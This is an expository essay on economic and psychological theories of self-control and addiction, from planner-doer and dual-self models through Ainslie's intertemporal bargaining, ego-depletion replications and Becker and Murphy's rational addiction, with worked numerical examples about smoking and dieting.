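Guilt is better than no restraint, but it takes away some of the man's pleasure and makes him too frugal. It leaves him so little enjoyment from spending that the planner moves most of the money to the second evening. The rule avoids both problems. It would work less well if the first evening were his best friend's birthday, because the planner would have to either foresee the exception or let the doer judge it. A rule may also need someone else to enforce it.

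Businesses face a similar choice. Shefrin and Thaler describe a bank owner who uses a scoring program and personal interviews to decide on loans. Interviews are expensive, but they reveal things the program misses, so they are worth the cost when the owner conducts them. If the owner hires an employee who judges borrowers equally well but doesn't keep the profits, the employee may be careless or lend to his friends. The owner may then do better to drop the interviews and rely on the score alone, even though some good borrowers will be turned down. Similarly, a dieter may rule out every dessert, including harmless ones, because he doesn't trust the self who will decide at the table.

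The owner can also choose something between a strict rule and full discretion, such as letting the employee decide only the borderline cases, checking a sample of his decisions, or tying his pay to the department's profits. People similarly allow themselves to borrow only for a house, write down what they eat, or take Antabuse, a drug that makes them sick if they drink alcohol. The analogy is limited because the bank's owner may not care whether the employee enjoys his work, whereas the planner's only satisfaction comes from what the doers enjoy. Any guilt the planner imposes on them is therefore a loss to the planner too.

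The model explains some financial habits that otherwise look foolish. For years Americans put money into Christmas clubs, savings accounts that paid no interest and locked the money up until the holidays. Others borrowed against their own savings accounts at a higher rate than the accounts paid, when they could have withdrawn the money. Both habits make sense for a planner who is afraid that the doer would spend any accessible savings.

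Shefrin and Thaler also predicted that a compulsory pension would raise people's total saving, because it saves money for them without any effort of will. A 1965 study by Phillip Cagan found that people with pension plans saved more in other ways as well. Alicia Munnell reanalysed his data and found no clear effect on other saving, so the pensions still added to the total. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work from 2014 in support. However, these findings could arise without a planner, because keen savers may look for employers who offer pensions, and people who never read their pension statements wouldn't cut their other saving.

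In a Denver survey, researchers asked people what bonus today would be as good to them as $100 in a year. The average answers implied discount rates between 36% and 122% a year, depending on the question and the group. Most of these people thought they could borrow at 5% to 20%. People that impatient should be eager to borrow at those rates, but 81% said they wouldn't borrow $1,000 in cash. The researchers concluded that their questions had exaggerated people's impatience, but Shefrin and Thaler thought the answers might be genuine. They suggested that people have rules against borrowing but none that cover a surprise bonus, so the doer answers the question about the bonus. If so, an observer measuring someone's impatience will get a much higher figure from choices that no rule covers than from choices that a rule covers.

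### The same lunch with one self or two

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), kept the struggle and dropped the second self. They looked at how people choose between menus, meaning sets of options from which they will pick something later. In standard theory a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it, so an extra option can never do any harm. Gul and Pesendorfer gave each option two numbers instead. One, u, is how good the option is in the person's cool judgement, and the other, v, is how tempting it is. A menu is then worth

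max(u + v) − max v

The person picks the option with the highest u + v. The last term in the utility formula is how tempting the most tempting option on the menu is, whether or not she picks it.

Suppose a salad has u = 3 and v = 0, while a burger has u = 0 and v = 2.

| Menu | She eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Burger only | Burger | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 3 − 2 = 1 |
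| Salad and burger, if the burger's v is 4 | Burger | 4 − 4 = 0 |

When both are on the menu and v = 2, she orders the salad, but resisting the burger leaves her 2 units worse off. She would pay up to that much for a restaurant that didn't serve burgers, even though she was never going to order one. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter who knew she would order the salad would pay nothing, because she cares only about what she will end up eating. When v is 4, resisting would leave her worse off by more than the salad is worth, so she eats the burger, and having the salad on the menu makes no difference.

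This woman has one consistent ranking of menus throughout, and in the morning she already knows what she will order and what the consequences will be. But if she eats the burger at lunch, she is still doing what she judged worse in the morning, so she lapses by the definition used here.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine put the second self back in 2006. Dean (2022), in *Time Preferences*, sets out their model, in which a long-run self plays a game against a series of short-run selves. All of them enjoy the same things, but each short-run self cares only about the present, and the short-run self is the one who acts. The long-run self can first use self-control, which changes what the short-run self wants at the price of some enjoyment. For every action there is a cheapest amount of self-control that would bring it about. Once we subtract that cost from the enjoyment the action brings, the game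 turns into an ordinary problem with a single decision-maker, who maximises the discounted sum of

enjoyment now − cost of self-control

In the simplest version, the cost is proportional to the enjoyment that the short-run self has to give up:

cost = λ × (most enjoyment available now − enjoyment from the chosen option)

Suppose, as in the table, that the burger brings 2 units of enjoyment at lunch and 2 units of harm later, while the salad brings nothing at lunch and 3 units of benefit later. With λ = 1, the salad is worth 3 to the long-run self, minus 2 for holding back the short-run self, which leaves 1. The burger is worth 2 − 2 = 0 and needs no self-control, so the person eats the salad. With λ = 2, the salad is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the person eats the burger.

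So a waiter who knew everything about this customer's choices, including which restaurants she avoided, still couldn't tell whether she had one self or two. The Nobel committee mentions a similar result by Roland Bénabou and Marek Pycia, who showed in 2002 that Gul and Pesendorfer's theory can be rewritten as a contest between a planner and a doer. Choices can distinguish the models if self-control gets harder the more of it a person uses, so that resisting one large temptation is harder than resisting two half its size. Fudenberg and Levine's model allows for this, but Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't.

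Dean also works out what the simple version implies for saving. If enjoyment grows with the logarithm of spending, a person saves the same fraction of their wealth in every period:

fraction saved = δ / (1 + (1 − δ)λ)

A person with δ = 0.9 and no temptation saves 90%. With temptation at λ = 2, the same person saves 75%. But someone with δ = 0.75 and no temptation would also save 75%, so we can't tell from savings alone whether a person is patient but finds restraint hard, or is less patient and has nothing to restrain. We could tell the two apart by offering to lock their savings away, because only the tempted person would welcome the offer.

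Fudenberg and Levine also used the idea to explain a puzzle about gambling. People turn down small bets in the laboratory so often that, if the shape of their utility function were the reason, they would have to turn down extremely favourable large ones. On the dual-self account, people spend a small prize straight away, so they compare it with the cash they meant to spend that day, which makes it look big. They save a large prize and compare it with everything they own. This supports the model, since Fudenberg and Levine didn't design it around bets, although other theories explain the same refusals.

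### Looking for two selves in the brain

Brain scans might show whether there are two selves, even if choices can't. Shefrin and Thaler suggested in 1988 that the planner might be the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in long-range planning, and the doer the limbic system, an evolutionarily older set of structures involved in emotion and desire.

Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues tested something close to this in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004). They scanned people who were choosing between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. Sometimes the earlier certificate was available the same day, and sometimes both were weeks away. Limbic areas closely connected to the dopamine system were more active when a certificate was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the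 delays. When people chose the later certificate over an immediate one, the second group was relatively more active than the first. The two groups look very much like β and δ, since one responds to immediate rewards and the other weighs rewards at all dates.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher came to a different conclusion in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value during Intertemporal Choice* (2007). They offered each person $20 immediately or a larger sum after a delay of up to six months, and worked out from the choices how steeply that person discounted. Because the immediate offer never changed, any change in brain activity from one question to the next had to come from the delayed offer. Activity in much the same limbic areas rose with the amount, fell with the delay, and followed each person's own discount curve, so it faded slowly in patient people. If these areas belonged to an impatient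 self, their response to delayed money should have faded faster than the person's choices implied.

Kable and Glimcher's finding also suggests that McClure and Laibson's team may have mistaken a signal of value for one of impatience. People generally value money today more than money in a month, so a brain area that tracks how much they value an offer will be more active when some of the money is available today.

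This is strong evidence against putting the doer in those particular areas, but weaker evidence against two systems of any kind, because two processes might each contribute to a value that the brain then represents in one place. Fudenberg and Levine's model similarly produces a single total, after subtracting the disutility of the long-run self's self-control. Even a clean separation in the scanner would have shown two processes, not two selves. Separate parts of the brain handle colour and movement, and nobody concludes from this that a person has two selves.

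*Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) relies less on anatomy. Shefrin links the doer to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking, which is automatic and effortless, and the planner to slow thinking, which is deliberate and takes work. He argues that models in which successive selves play a game against each other treat people as if they did a great deal of slow thinking instantly and without effort, and he believes the evidence favours two systems. He is right that few people solve games by working backwards from the end of their lives. But the division between fast and slow thinking does not always match the one between short-sighted and far-sighted behaviour. Most people brush their teeth without thinking, though the benefit may be thirty years away. The smoker did plenty of slow thinking when she put on her coat, walked to the shop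 and paid.

### Are the selves more than a metaphor?

Elster was interested in which self was authentic, but he didn't believe there were really two. In the introduction to *The Multiple Self* (1986), he argued that, apart from pathological cases, there is exactly one person, who may have conflicting motives and has to sort them out. He saw no benefit in imagining smaller people in conflict inside that person.

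Shefrin and Thaler took an argument for two selves from the political scientist Donald McIntosh, who thought self-control was a paradox unless one part of the mind controls another. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is a fairly good answer to this. Their diner has a single ranking of menus, but she still resists a burger, finds resisting unpleasant and tries to avoid having to do it.

The number two is also rather arbitrary. Schelling describes people who tell themselves that they may sleep late only if they give up watching baseball later. He tried this and found it could work. The example needs three selves, one that wants to stay in bed, another that will have to turn off the baseball, and a third that made the rule the night before. Shefrin and Thaler's model has a new doer for every period. If theorists can add a self whenever an example requires one, it is hard to believe that those selves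 existed before the theory.

Schelling usually replied that he meant the two selves only "as if". An economist can use them to predict who will pay for a room without a television, just as an engineer uses the centre of gravity without supposing that there is anything special at that spot. Yet in the 1982 lecture he admitted that the more he thought about it, the less he saw why the literal version should be ruled out. Surgery or drugs can change what someone wants so much that others speak of a different person, and if the change were reversible, the two might alternate in one body. Perhaps ordinary body chemistry does something similar on a smaller scale. The smoker is a poor candidate for the literal version, because on the twelfth evening she remembers why she wanted to quit, and the next morning she regrets the cigarette as something she did herself.

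The choice of words matters most for a friend who is thinking of hiding the smoker's cigarettes. If she is two people, he is taking something from one to benefit the other and should ask whether that is fair, whereas if she is one person, he has to ask whether he is helping her or interfering. Calling one part of her the planner and saying that it cares about her whole life can also make it seem that this part ought to win, before anyone has argued that it should. Shefrin and Thaler assume that the planner has this concern for her whole life, and nothing in the smoker's behaviour proves it.

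If the two selves are treated as separate people, a further difficulty is that they can't bargain face to face. Two people who disagree about smoking can agree to allow it only on Saturdays, but the New Year self and the evening self are never present at the same time. As a reviewer of Schelling's work wrote in Partisan Review (1984), they "cannot sit down to talk". Schelling accepted that this made bargaining hard, though perhaps not impossible. Each self, while in charge, could appoint a lawyer, and the two lawyers could meet and settle on terms. He admitted that no court would enforce the settlement, but the example shows that two parties can in principle reach an agreement without meeting.

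Shefrin and Thaler avoid the problem because their planner is present the whole time. But their planner manages the doers instead of bargaining with them, and bargaining would fail anyway, since a doer who cares only about this evening has no reason to keep a promise. Ainslie thinks the selves don't need to meet or be managed. People who treat what they do tonight as a sign of what they will do on later nights can reach agreements with themselves that hold without outside enforcement, a separate faculty of will, or brain centres with incompatible goals. He accepts that this makes behaviour harder to predict. Someone who knew every incentive the smoker faced on the twelfth evening might still be unable to predict whether she would smoke, because that would also depend on what she expected of herself.

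## How could a person bargain with their own future selves?

Ainslie, a psychiatrist, thinks that willpower gets its strength from the way people predict their own later choices.

In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso use "interest" to mean the habits a person has learned for getting one kind of reward. A smoker's interest in smoking includes ways of getting cigarettes, and her interest in healthy lungs includes ways of making smoking harder for herself. Because hyperbolic discount curves cross, her interest in healthy lungs prevails at New Year, but her interest in smoking prevails on an evening when she could smoke. Ainslie and Monterosso think a person is more like a modern state, whose leaders get their way only by winning votes, than like the monarchy Elizabethan writers described, with the brain ruling a rebellious stomach.

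If they are right, willpower has to come from desires the smoker already has. They think it comes from deciding about many evenings at once.

### Many evenings at once

Suppose a smoker values a cigarette at 60 on any evening, and abstaining brings a benefit worth 100 the next day. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, so a reward counts for half its value when it is one day away, a third when it is two days away, and so on. If she decides one evening at a time, she compares 60 for smoking with 50 for abstaining and smokes every time. The table shows what happens if she makes a single decision for several evenings.

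| Evenings settled together | Smoke on all of them | Abstain on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 110.0 | 108.3 |
| 4 | 125.0 | 128.3 |

With four evenings in the bundle, she prefers to abstain. Smoking tonight is worth 10 more to her than abstaining tonight. Seen from tonight, tomorrow's cigarette is worth 30 and the benefit of refusing it is worth 33.3, so abstaining tomorrow is worth 3.3 more than smoking. On each of the two evenings after that, abstaining is worth 5 more. The three later evenings therefore add up to 13.3 in favour of abstaining, which outweighs the 10 in favour of smoking tonight. The first two of them would add up to only 8.3, which is not enough.

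Bundling never changes an exponential discounter's mind. For any number of evenings, the two totals are

smoking: 60 × (1 + δ + δ² + …)

abstaining: 100δ × (1 + δ + δ² + …)

The sums in brackets are identical, so she only has to compare 60 with 100δ, as she does for a single evening. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, bundling can change her choice. With β at 1/2 and δ at 1, smoking is worth 60 against 50 for one evening, but 90 against 100 for two evenings chosen together. If people become more patient when they choose in bundles, that is evidence against exponential discounting, but it doesn't show which of the other two curves they have.

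### Just this once

The smoker has an even better plan, which is to smoke tonight and abstain on the next three evenings. Its total is 138.3, higher than the total for abstaining on all four. Scott-Kakures (2002), in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, illustrates the problem with the novelist John Cheever, who wrote in his journals that he woke at three in the morning disgusted by drink and reached for the whiskey every noon. At noon, Cheever probably still preferred a future of sober days to one of drunken days, but a drink now followed by sober days appealed to him most.

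But the smoker will find an exception just as attractive tomorrow. If she makes one every evening, she smokes on all four, which she likes less than abstaining on all four. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. When the same players meet repeatedly, they may cooperate because each expects a betrayal today to lead to betrayals later.

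The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that bargaining with future selves can't be a true prisoner's dilemma, because nobody is ever moved to retaliate against their own past self. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, replies that the later selves don't need to retaliate. If a smoker's later selves know that she smoked tonight, they have less reason to expect the selves after them to abstain, and so less reason to abstain themselves. Ainslie once had a roomful of people choose in turn between taking a dollar and adding ten cents to everyone's total, including their own. Choosing the ten cents costs a player 90 cents, which the player recovers only if at least nine later players do the same. The players could not punish anyone who had gone before them, but each had a reason to care about setting a precedent.

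A precedent matters more the more tonight's choice changes what the smoker expects herself to do later. Suppose she thinks she will either abstain on all the later evenings or smoke on all of them. Smoking tonight gains her 10. With three evenings to come, abstaining on all of them is worth 13.3 more to her than smoking on all of them, so she should abstain tonight only if smoking would lower her chance of abstaining later by more than 75 percentage points. Few people think one cigarette has that large an effect. But with 29 evenings to come, the difference is 73, and a drop of 14 points is enough to make abstaining tonight the better choice.

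This is why a personal rule can help. If her rule is "I don't smoke", any cigarette breaks it and is evidence that she will smoke again, whereas no single cigarette is evidence of much if she is only "cutting down". A rule can have exceptions, such as one cigarette on her birthday, as long as they are rare and she can tell them apart from excuses she could use every week.

Personal rules also make it harder to infer preferences from choices. She refuses a cigarette that is worth 60 to her because she is deciding about a month of evenings. An observer who knows her discount curve and sees her refuse might conclude that the cigarette was worth less than 50 to her.

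### Bundles in the laboratory

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello gave college students choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, using money in one experiment and food in another. In one condition the students chose once a week for five weeks, and in another they made a single choice in the first week that covered all five. Ainslie and Monterosso report that the students chose the larger reward more often when they made a single choice. The students also chose it more often, but by a smaller margin, when the experimenters only suggested that the current week's choice might predict later ones.

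Ainslie and Monterosso found the same pattern in rats. They measured how much immediate sugar water a rat valued as highly as 150 microlitres delivered after a three-second delay. Each choice determined the reward for either one trial or three in a row. All eight rats tolerated more delay when their choice applied to three trials. Rats have no ideals of self-discipline, so the result is hard to attribute to culture or to a wish to please the experimenter.

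These experiments support the first half of the theory, that choosing in bundles makes the larger reward more attractive. The second half is that people can bundle their own choices by treating each one as a precedent. In the rat experiment and the main condition of the student experiment, the experimenter bundled the choices. Only the students who heard the suggestion had to do it themselves. Ainslie concedes that the results of this work, including a later study by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, "have not been dramatic", and attributes this to short series and small rewards.

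A more direct test produced evidence against Ainslie's bargaining theory. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had 200 adults do long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Two days before each task, the participants said how much of it they intended to do and how much they thought they would really do. The experimenters also asked them beforehand how much they expected to revise their second forecast after seeing how the first task went. If the bargaining theory is right, people should know that doing poorly this week is a sign they will do poorly next week, but the participants showed little awareness of this. Ainslie answers that nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably didn't think of their intentions as resolutions. This is a fair point about the design, but if the theory holds only for resolutions people care about, it will be hard to test with any task an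 experimenter can assign.

### What one cigarette reveals

Ainslie and Monterosso rely partly on a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day starting tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. Refusing tonight's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, tonight's cigarette seems harmless. Either way, she may as well smoke, so they conclude that abstaining tonight matters only as a precedent.

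The conclusion goes a little too far. Suppose each cigarette strengthened the next day's craving through its effect on the brain. The angel's promise would make that stronger craving harmless too, since it fixes what she does tomorrow however strong the craving is. So the example shows that tonight's cigarette matters because it affects later smoking, but not whether it does so through nicotine or through her expectations. A 1977 experiment that Ainslie cites separated the two kinds of effect in alcoholics. They felt craving after they believed they had drunk alcohol, but the alcohol itself did not have this effect.

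In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004) explain how a smoker can learn about herself from having smoked a cigarette, even though she knew her motives at the time. In their model, a person is biased towards the present but doesn't fully know how strongly. She feels the strength of this bias during a temptation but can't accurately recall the feeling later. She can recall what she did, and she infers from this what kind of person she is. If she remembered her motives perfectly, she would learn nothing more from the act.

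As an example of such an inference, the smoker could be either strong-willed, in which case she lapses on 5% of evenings, or weak-willed, in which case she lapses on 30%. She starts out thinking the two equally likely. After one lapse, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence that she is strong-willed from 50% to about 14%. An evening of abstaining raises it much less, because even weak-willed people abstain on most evenings. She would need to abstain for six evenings in a row to get back to 50%.

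Bénabou and Tirole show that people with the same tastes can behave differently because some have more faith in their willpower, and so have more to lose by lapsing. They also show that people control themselves better when the temptation will come again and when they are likely to remember a lapse, which is a reason to keep a diary. Outside control can backfire. A smoker who spends a month in a clinic where she can't smoke learns nothing about her willpower, and may trust it too little afterwards to test it.

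The model helps to answer another of Bratman's objections, which Scott-Kakures thinks is still pressing. The objection is that a smoker who abstained yesterday may use that fact to predict what she will do today, but it is an odd basis for deciding what to do. However, whether abstaining today is worth the trouble depends on whether she will keep it up, and yesterday's abstinence is evidence about that. Similarly, a runner may look at her training times when deciding whether to enter a marathon. This answer works only while the smoker is really unsure about herself. After twenty failed attempts she would learn very little from one more lapse, and the fear of setting a precedent should lose its force. Ainslie says, in a passage Bénabou and Tirole quote, that a choice matters most to someone who has lapsed often enough to know that self-control will be a problem, but not so often as to give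 up hope.

A related objection is that tonight's choice may predict later ones without causing them. If smoking only reveals a weakness the smoker has anyway, refusing the cigarette won't make her stronger, any more than staying away from the doctor makes a patient healthier. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, though, smoking tonight does affect later choices, because a smoker who concludes from it that she is weak stops trying. People also sometimes act for the sake of good news alone. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the pain was a sign of a healthy heart held out longer, and those who believed it was a sign of a bad heart took their hands out sooner, even though this could not change the condition of their hearts.

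### What willpower costs

Treating every choice as a test of willpower can become compulsive. Bénabou and Tirole show that someone with little confidence in her will may be so afraid of looking weak to herself that she refuses pleasures she would have been right to enjoy. They attribute miserliness, workaholism and some anorexia to this fear, and predict that such behavior will be more common where people can't easily check whether an excuse was genuine. People who expect to be too strict with themselves also seem to use commitment devices. In one experiment Bénabou and Tirole cite, about a quarter of people offered a prize chose a massage, a gourmet meal or something similar over cash worth as much or more. Some explained that they would only have spent the cash on things like rent. When the prize was credit towards groceries, 92% took the cash.

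People can also argue like lawyers about what their own rules allow. The smoker can ask whether a wedding counts as a birthday, much as Schelling ate token sandwiches so that he could call them the evening meal. Ainslie thinks this kind of bargaining is tiring because a lot is at stake. If the smoker allows herself an exception and later decides it was only an excuse, she has weakened the rule as well as smoked the cigarette.

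After clearly breaking a rule they have set themselves, people often give up altogether. Psychologists call this the abstinence violation effect and have described it in smokers, dieters, binge eaters and alcoholics. Failure in one area can also lead to failure in others, and a person may give up on the first area to prevent this. Ainslie imagines a student who loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class. She could take this as a sign that she will fail to face other fears too. To protect her courage elsewhere, she may decide that she can't talk in class and stop trying. He suggests that many smokers accept their smoking for the same reason, because each failed attempt to quit would reduce the confidence they need for other things. An observer who saw such a smoker smoking contentedly might well conclude that she had no wish to quit.

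### Resolve and suppression

For most of his career, Ainslie used "willpower" to mean only this bargaining. In 2021 he renamed it "resolve" and distinguished it from "suppression", which means keeping one's attention off a temptation or reducing the appetite for it. He compares a person to a legislature in which some members want to protect an unpopular measure. They can attach it to a larger, more popular bill, as resolve ties abstaining tonight to abstaining from then on. Suppression is like refusing to let opponents speak, which works only while the measure's supporters hold the floor.

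Ainslie argues that suppression always takes effort, whereas firm resolve may take none. A person who runs every morning stops debating whether to run and calls it a habit. But if she is delighted when a storm gives her a good reason to stay in, running isn't simply what she prefers. And if she skips a few mornings without an excuse, the habit may collapse even after hundreds of runs. Ainslie takes this as a sign that she had been keeping a bargain all along.

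Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but say that the effortless cases are habits formed by earlier resolve and no longer count as resolve. Ainslie replies that the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "resolve". He seems right, since both sides agree that the effortless cases follow an earlier struggle.

A more damaging commentary came from Alison Harris, whose experiment Ainslie had cited as evidence of suppression. She had recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they chose foods, sometimes freely and sometimes while trying to control their diet. Harris points out that their brains responded to the taste of the food about equally in both conditions, but responded much more strongly to its healthiness when they were trying to control their diet. They seem to have resisted by giving more weight to health, without suppressing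 their appetite. This counts against Ainslie's account of suppression but largely not against his account of resolve, since resolve also works by giving a person more to weigh against the temptation.

Metcalfe and Jacobs, in *Stress and imagining future selves*, argue that resolve depends on being able to imagine one's future selves, which they think stress interferes with. Ainslie answers that the marathon runners and firefighters they mention must be using resolve to keep going at all. Inzlicht and Friese (2021), in *Willpower is overrated*, doubt that resisting temptation achieves much. In some studies of daily life, people who tried to resist succeeded less than half the time. But a study that counts struggles will miss people whose resolve is so firm that they no longer struggle, so its figures may reflect suppression more than resolve.

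Brain scans might show whether someone is following a personal rule or resisting temptation through effort. Part of the prefrontal cortex is more active when people resist a temptation, and disrupting it makes them choose earlier rewards more often. In one experiment, men could wait up to ten seconds for a more appealing erotic picture. This area was less active when they committed themselves to waiting in advance than when they had to hold out. Ainslie predicts that a personal rule would also reduce its activity, but when he wrote, researchers had tested only outside commitments.

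### Refusing to think again

Bratman and another philosopher, Richard Holton, offer a simpler account of willpower. The smoker made a resolution at New Year, and a resolution is a decision that one does not reopen when tempted. Holton adds that temptation often changes what people judge best as well as what they want. By the time she puts on her coat, the smoker may sincerely think that one cigarette would do no harm. If so, reconsidering would be a mistake, because the craving has already distorted her judgement.

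On a hyperbolic discount curve, the evening ranking is just another ranking, but on Holton's view it may rest on a false belief about what one cigarette will do. If so, that false belief would be a reason to interpret the lapse as an error.

The account needs a rule for when refusing to reconsider is sensible, since a person who never reconsidered would keep even a foolish resolution. Some philosophers propose that she should keep a plan that was reasonable when she made it, unless she has since learned something unexpected that would have made it unreasonable. A craving at nine in the evening is predictable, so it would not justify dropping the plan. It is harder to explain what would motivate her to follow this advice during the craving. The philosopher Chandra Sripada raised this problem for several theories of self-control. Bargaining theory can solve it, because the fear of losing a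 whole future of abstinence is a motive she can feel during the temptation. Bratman has since moved closer to this view. According to Ainslie, he now allows people to redefine a resolution within limits set by the fear of regret.

The two accounts give different advice. Ainslie compares Holton's advice to that of Ignatius Loyola, who told people not to imagine sinful acts. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous do nearly the opposite when they "play the tape through", picturing the first drink and then its likely consequences, perhaps as far as an arrest or a hospital stay. Many of them use this technique, which suggests that people can resist a temptation while thinking about it, though it doesn't show that they resist better that way.

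Other evidence fits both accounts. Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath feel no urge to smoke that day, and flight attendants feel none during flights, although both groups have strong urges at other times. Ainslie thinks the urge disappears because they are certain they won't give in. Holton could say that it disappears because they never reconsider whether to smoke. The flight attendants also abstain largely because their employer requires it.

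### Does willpower run out?

If willpower means suppressing a thought, it may tire like a muscle. In the 1990s the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his students proposed that all acts of self-control draw on one limited supply of energy, so that a person who has just resisted a biscuit will give up sooner on an unrelated task. This effect, which they called ego depletion, would compete with the bargaining theory, because the smoker's relapse would depend on how much energy she had already used that day and not on what she expected of herself.

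Hundreds of small experiments seemed to confirm ego depletion, but two large replications did not. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, as Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* reported in 2016. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. A project led by Vohs (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06, which was also not significant. The effect rose to 0.08 and became significant only when the researchers included participants whom their own rules excluded.

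The latest large study did find an effect. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, suspected that earlier experimenters hadn't tired people enough. They gave 2,078 people in 14 samples a demanding task for 30 to 40 minutes, which required looking away from a signal that drew their eyes. A second task then required them to hold back a response. The tired group did worse by 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations, and the result hardly varied between samples.

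Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, says the new result should settle the case in his favour. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, also finds it convincing, but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue and does not validate the thousand or so older studies, most of which tired people for only a few minutes. They disagree less about the mechanism than the titles suggest. Baumeister now says that depleted people are conserving energy rather than out of it, since they can perform well again if given a good enough incentive. Inzlicht likewise describes tired people as less willing to make an effort, not unable to. An earlier experiment that Ainslie cites supports this view, because people who only expected to do a demanding task later showed the same loss of self-control as people who had already done one.

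So the evidence now favours tiredness after long effort over the idea that a few minutes of restraint can use up a fuel. This fits the view that suppression becomes less worthwhile the longer it goes on. None of these studies tested resolve, because participants had made no prior resolution about tasks such as controlling where they looked on a screen. A long day at work may help to explain why the smoker gave in during the evening. It doesn't explain why she was smoking nine evenings in ten by February, because she had slept in between. Nicotine or a collapse of confidence after the first cigarette could explain that.

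## Is relapse a choice, a change of taste or a malfunction?

People who have smoked for ten years usually crave a cigarette more than beginners do and enjoy it less. But in every model so far, a cigarette was worth the same to the smoker however many she had smoked before. Economists and neuroscientists have built the effects of past use into their models of addiction in different ways, and they draw different conclusions from a relapse.

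### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts follow a consistent plan and their underlying preferences never change. A smoker's habit, however, grows with smoking and fades with abstinence, and a stronger habit makes the next cigarette more worth having. In their model, the smoker foresees all this when deciding whether to smoke.

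Suppose a year of smoking leaves a woman with a habit for the following year, and that she gets this much enjoyment from a year:

| | If she abstains | If she smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Without a habit | 10 | 12 |
| With a habit | 3 | 9 |

Suppose smoking adds 2 units to a person's well-being in a year when she has no habit and 6 when she has one, but the habit makes her worse off whether or not she smokes. Let her discount factor be 0.8 per year. If she already has a habit, quitting gives her one bad year followed by good ones, with a discounted total of 43. Smoking for the rest of a long life gives her 45, so she carries on. If she has no habit, never smoking gives her 50 and taking it up gives her 48, so she doesn't start. A smoker and a non-smoker can therefore have the same preferences and patience, and differ only in whether they started with a habit.

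A temporary shock can turn a nonsmoker into a smoker. If a bad year makes smoking worth 3 units more than usual, taking it up is worth 51, so she starts. She keeps smoking after the bad year ends because she now has a habit. Becker and Murphy mention soldiers who became addicted to drugs under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. Most quit after they came home, but many did not.

In the full model, the habit is a stock S that grows with consumption c and fades at a rate d:

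change in S = c − dS

Smoking more now leads to smoking more later if

(σ + 2d) × A > B

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, A is how much a larger stock adds to the value of one more cigarette, and B is how fast the harm from each addition to the stock rises as the stock grows. Past smoking therefore has to increase the attraction of a cigarette by more than it increases the future harm, which is more likely if the person cares little about the future or the habit fades quickly.

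On this theory, the smoker's relapse on the twelfth evening was not a failure of will. Becker and Murphy expect many failed attempts, because quitting hurts at first and people don't know which method will make it bearable, so they may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging. The smoker paid $300 to find out whether a programme would work for her, and it didn't. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will do it once they find a way to make the long-term benefits large enough compared with the short-term drawbacks.

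Binges can also be explained without a second self. If the desire to eat builds up and fades faster than body weight does, a consistent planner may eat more and more until weight becomes a problem, cut back until thin, and then start again.

### Do addicts look ahead?

If they do, news about next year's prices should affect how much they smoke this year. Suppose the government announces a permanent tax, starting next year, that will cost smokers the equivalent of 1 unit a year. For the woman in her bad year, taking up smoking is now worth only 49.4, because she would have to go through quitting next year, so she doesn't start. Someone who ignored the future would still smoke this year.

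Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy ran this test on data from American states between 1955 and 1985, and found that cigarette sales were lower when prices were about to rise the following year. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, doubted that smokers could have known about the coming price rises. Legislatures enacted only 8 of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead. Sales are also a poor measure of smoking, because people stock up. California announced in November 1988 that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed for a separate trend in each state, higher taxes next year were associated with more smoking this year.

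Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, showed that milk, eggs and oranges also pass the standard test. Consumption of many things changes slowly, which can look like addiction in the statistics. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, reanalysed the same Canadian data with an equation that predicts consumption from past consumption and prices but leaves out future consumption. Milk, eggs and oranges no longer looked addictive, but cigarettes still did. The new equation deals well with the milk problem, but not with the problem of smokers who had no way of knowing next year's tax.

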